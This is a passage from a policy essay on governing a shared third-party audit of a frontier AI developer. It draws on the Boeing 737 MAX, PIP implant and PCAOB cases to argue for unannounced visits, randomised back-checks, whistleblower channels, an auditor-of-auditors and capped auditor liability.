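The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, which killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the US regulator, the FAA, still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

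The FAA then invited NASA and nine other aviation authorities to join it in a review, which reported that October. The reviewers found that Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The reviewers saw signs that some of these employees faced undue pressure, and concluded that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists.

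Other authorities then did more of the work themselves. The EU's aviation agency refused to let the FAA approve Boeing's changes on its behalf, reviewed parts of the design beyond MCAS and ran its own test flights. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. Canada also did its own review and required an extra procedure for pilots.

The groundings are encouraging for a shared AI audit because they show that regulators can rely on another authority's work for years and still overrule it within two days. But the regulators acted only after the second crash, and none had caught the fault beforehand. Grounding an aircraft after two similar accidents also takes much less expertise than judging whether the repair is safe. Australia would need only a handful of staff to ban Larkfield's model after a disaster, but it would need people who understood the model to decide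 when to allow it back.

### Safeguards

The members should have the right to send the auditor to Larkfield without notice. After the PIP scandal, the EU told notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every three years. An auditor already working on site should also make unannounced requests, such as asking at 3 pm for all of last week's approval records by 4 pm.

Back-checks were part of the Gujarat reform, and how much they catch depends on how much of the audit they repeat. Suppose the auditor checks Larkfield against 40 criteria and does poor work on five of them. The levy sets aside $2 million for back-checks at four developers, which would pay to recheck about four randomly chosen criteria at each. The chance of picking at least one of the five is about 43%. Rechecking eight would cost twice as much and raise the chance to 69%.

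The auditor must not know in advance which criteria the checker will choose. The accounting firm KPMG gained this kind of advance knowledge when it hired people from its American regulator, the PCAOB, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The checker also has to collect its own evidence from Larkfield. If it only rereads the auditor's file, it will share the auditor's blind spots.

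Observers from the member regulators could accompany the auditor, as assessors do in the device scheme. They would see whether it asks hard questions, and they would gain some of the skill needed to review a repair themselves. The observers should not all come from the lead regulator, which has the closest relationship with the auditor and the most to lose if the auditor proves bad.

TÜV certified PIP for more than 12 years, three times the term proposed for Larkfield's auditor. A new auditor might have asked for purchasing totals that the old one had stopped thinking about. Rotation helps less if every firm on the panel trains its staff the same way.

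Getting a second opinion on the most serious findings could weaken the scheme if the members act only when both auditors agree. Suppose two auditors each miss a serious fault 30% of the time, independently. If both must report a fault before the members act, the members will miss 51% of serious faults (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If either auditor's finding is enough, they will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). A grade 5 finding should therefore stand while the members wait for the second opinion. They should also get a second opinion when the auditor reports no problem with the commitments where a missed fault would do the most harm, such as the protection of the weights.

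Employees can reveal faults that no record shows. PIP's staff knew about the hidden gel, and Larkfield's engineers would know about an emergency mode before any auditor did. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers who expose an important omission or deception. Employees should be able to report to the member regulators as well as to the auditor, since an engineer may want to complain that the auditor ignored a warning. The auditor's own junior staff need the same protection, because they are the most likely to see a senior colleague soften a finding.

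The members need the power to suspend an auditor's licence. With only three qualified organisations, a full suspension would leave a third of the developers without an auditor, so the members might never dare to use it. They also need milder steps, such as removing the lead auditor or barring the organisation from taking new clients. A suspension should trigger a review of the auditor's recent reports on every developer, and another organisation on the panel should be ready to take over its work.

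### Warning signs of a weak audit

| Sign | Why it is worrying | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several years without an adverse finding | TÜV reported no breach in 13 visits | The developer is careful |
| Many results just inside a limit | Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution this way | The developer aims for the limit |
| The auditor saw only records that the developer had selected | PIP's auditors could not find the gel that employees had hidden | The auditor chose the records from a complete index |
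| The developer's own staff did much of the checking | The FAA relied on Boeing employees | Only they can run the equipment, and the auditor watched |
| Findings became milder between the draft and the final report | The developer may have put pressure on the auditor | The developer corrected real mistakes |
| The audit took far less time than planned | The auditor may have skipped work | Better tools saved time |
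| An incident, a whistleblower or another regulator exposed a fault the auditor had missed | The auditor's methods may have a gap | The fault arose after the audit |

None of these signs proves that an audit was bad. When one appears, the members should back-check the work in question and impose penalties only for what the back-check finds.

Statistics on harm can reveal a problem too late. TÜV argued that the recorded rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants was about average from 2002 to 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a British review in 2012 put their rupture rate at double that of other implants. A developer with a dangerous security weakness may likewise have a perfect record until somebody steals the weights.

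### Who should oversee the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of American listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine them or revoke their registration. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees, so it doesn't depend on money from the audit firms it inspects. It also has full-time inspectors, who found poor Chinese audits once they gained access.

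If the United States created a version of the PCAOB for AI, one government would control it. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the commission, but the Senate dropped that part. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove an AI board's members, that its funding come from several sources, and that many of its seats go to people from outside the AI and audit industries.

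Alternatively, the member regulators could assess the auditor jointly, as the device regulators do. They could begin as soon as they signed their memorandum, and their staff would learn from the work. But they would be judging an auditor they had chosen, and a member might protect a firm based in its own country. The regulators might also lack the skill to assess it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and concluded that governments should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, which could take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US.

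| | Overseer modelled on the PCAOB | Joint assessment by the members |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law, or a treaty if several governments are to control it | A memorandum and the auditor's contract |
| Staff | Permanent inspectors | Officials borrowed from each member |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, loss of registration | Removal from the panel; refusal to accept reports |
| Main danger | One government or the audit industry gains control | Members defend their own choice of auditor |

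I would start with joint assessment. The PCAOB costs roughly $400 million a year, which is far too much for a scheme with three auditors and six developers. The members could instead hire perhaps six permanent specialists, who would choose the back-checks and report to all members equally. If the number of auditors grew to ten or more, or the members kept excusing poor work, it would be worth passing a law to create a separate board.

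Either kind of overseer has to find out what auditors missed. Bova recommends a payment scheme that penalises auditors only for faults they should have caught. This works only if governments keep a strong capacity to monitor the industry themselves, because a regulator that cannot tell when an auditor has failed will pay good and bad auditors alike.

### The auditor's liability

An auditor that never has to pay for its mistakes can save money by working carelessly, but no sensible firm will take the job if it has to pay for all the resulting harm.

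Suppose Larkfield's auditor earns $5 million a year and, even if it works carefully, faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a court will hold it responsible for a $10 billion disaster. Its expected liability is $10 million a year, twice its fee, so it declines the work. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditors might turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable.

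A cap on damages can solve this if it is set at the right level. Suppose that skipping some tests would save the auditor $200,000 and raise its chance of being held responsible from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. With a cap of $50 million, skipping the tests adds only $100,000 in expected liability, so the auditor saves money by skipping them. With a cap of $150 million, it adds $300,000, and the auditor is better off doing the tests. A careful auditor's expected liability would then be $150,000 a year, or 3% of its fee, which it could pass on to whoever pays for the audit.

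Nobody can estimate the real probabilities this precisely, but German law already combines a cap with an exception. Since 2021, it has limited the liability of a listed company's financial auditor to €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no limit for gross negligence. A shared scheme could copy that structure with a higher cap.

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs much further, with only a narrow exception for wilful misconduct. The French courts found that TÜV had been insufficiently vigilant, but did not find that it had joined in the fraud. Under a rule like the bill's, the women with PIP implants would probably have received nothing from TÜV. There was also little point in suing PIP, the manufacturer, because it went into liquidation in 2010.

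Brundage and colleagues prefer a conditional safe harbour, which protects auditors who can show that they followed established good practice. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover. To qualify for protection at Larkfield, the auditor might have to show that it had compared the list of runs with the computing bills, followed up every discrepancy and told the members what it couldn't check. It would then be protected even if it had missed a fault.

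The condition would work only if all four jurisdictions recognised it. Otherwise, a victim could sue wherever the auditor had the least protection, and the auditor would have to set its fees to cover liability in the harshest court. French courts reached conflicting conclusions about TÜV even though they applied the same European rules, so four legal systems would disagree even more. The members should at least agree on the standard of care and write it into the auditor's contract, although a contract cannot bind victims who never signed it.

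A small non-profit could not pay $150 million, so it would need insurance. The insurer should leave it to pay a meaningful part of each claim, or the cap would lose much of its effect. Even then, the PIP case suggests that lawsuits are too slow to deter bad audits on their own. A manager deciding in 2028 whether to skip a test might worry about losing the licence the following spring, but will not worry much about a court judgment in 2044.
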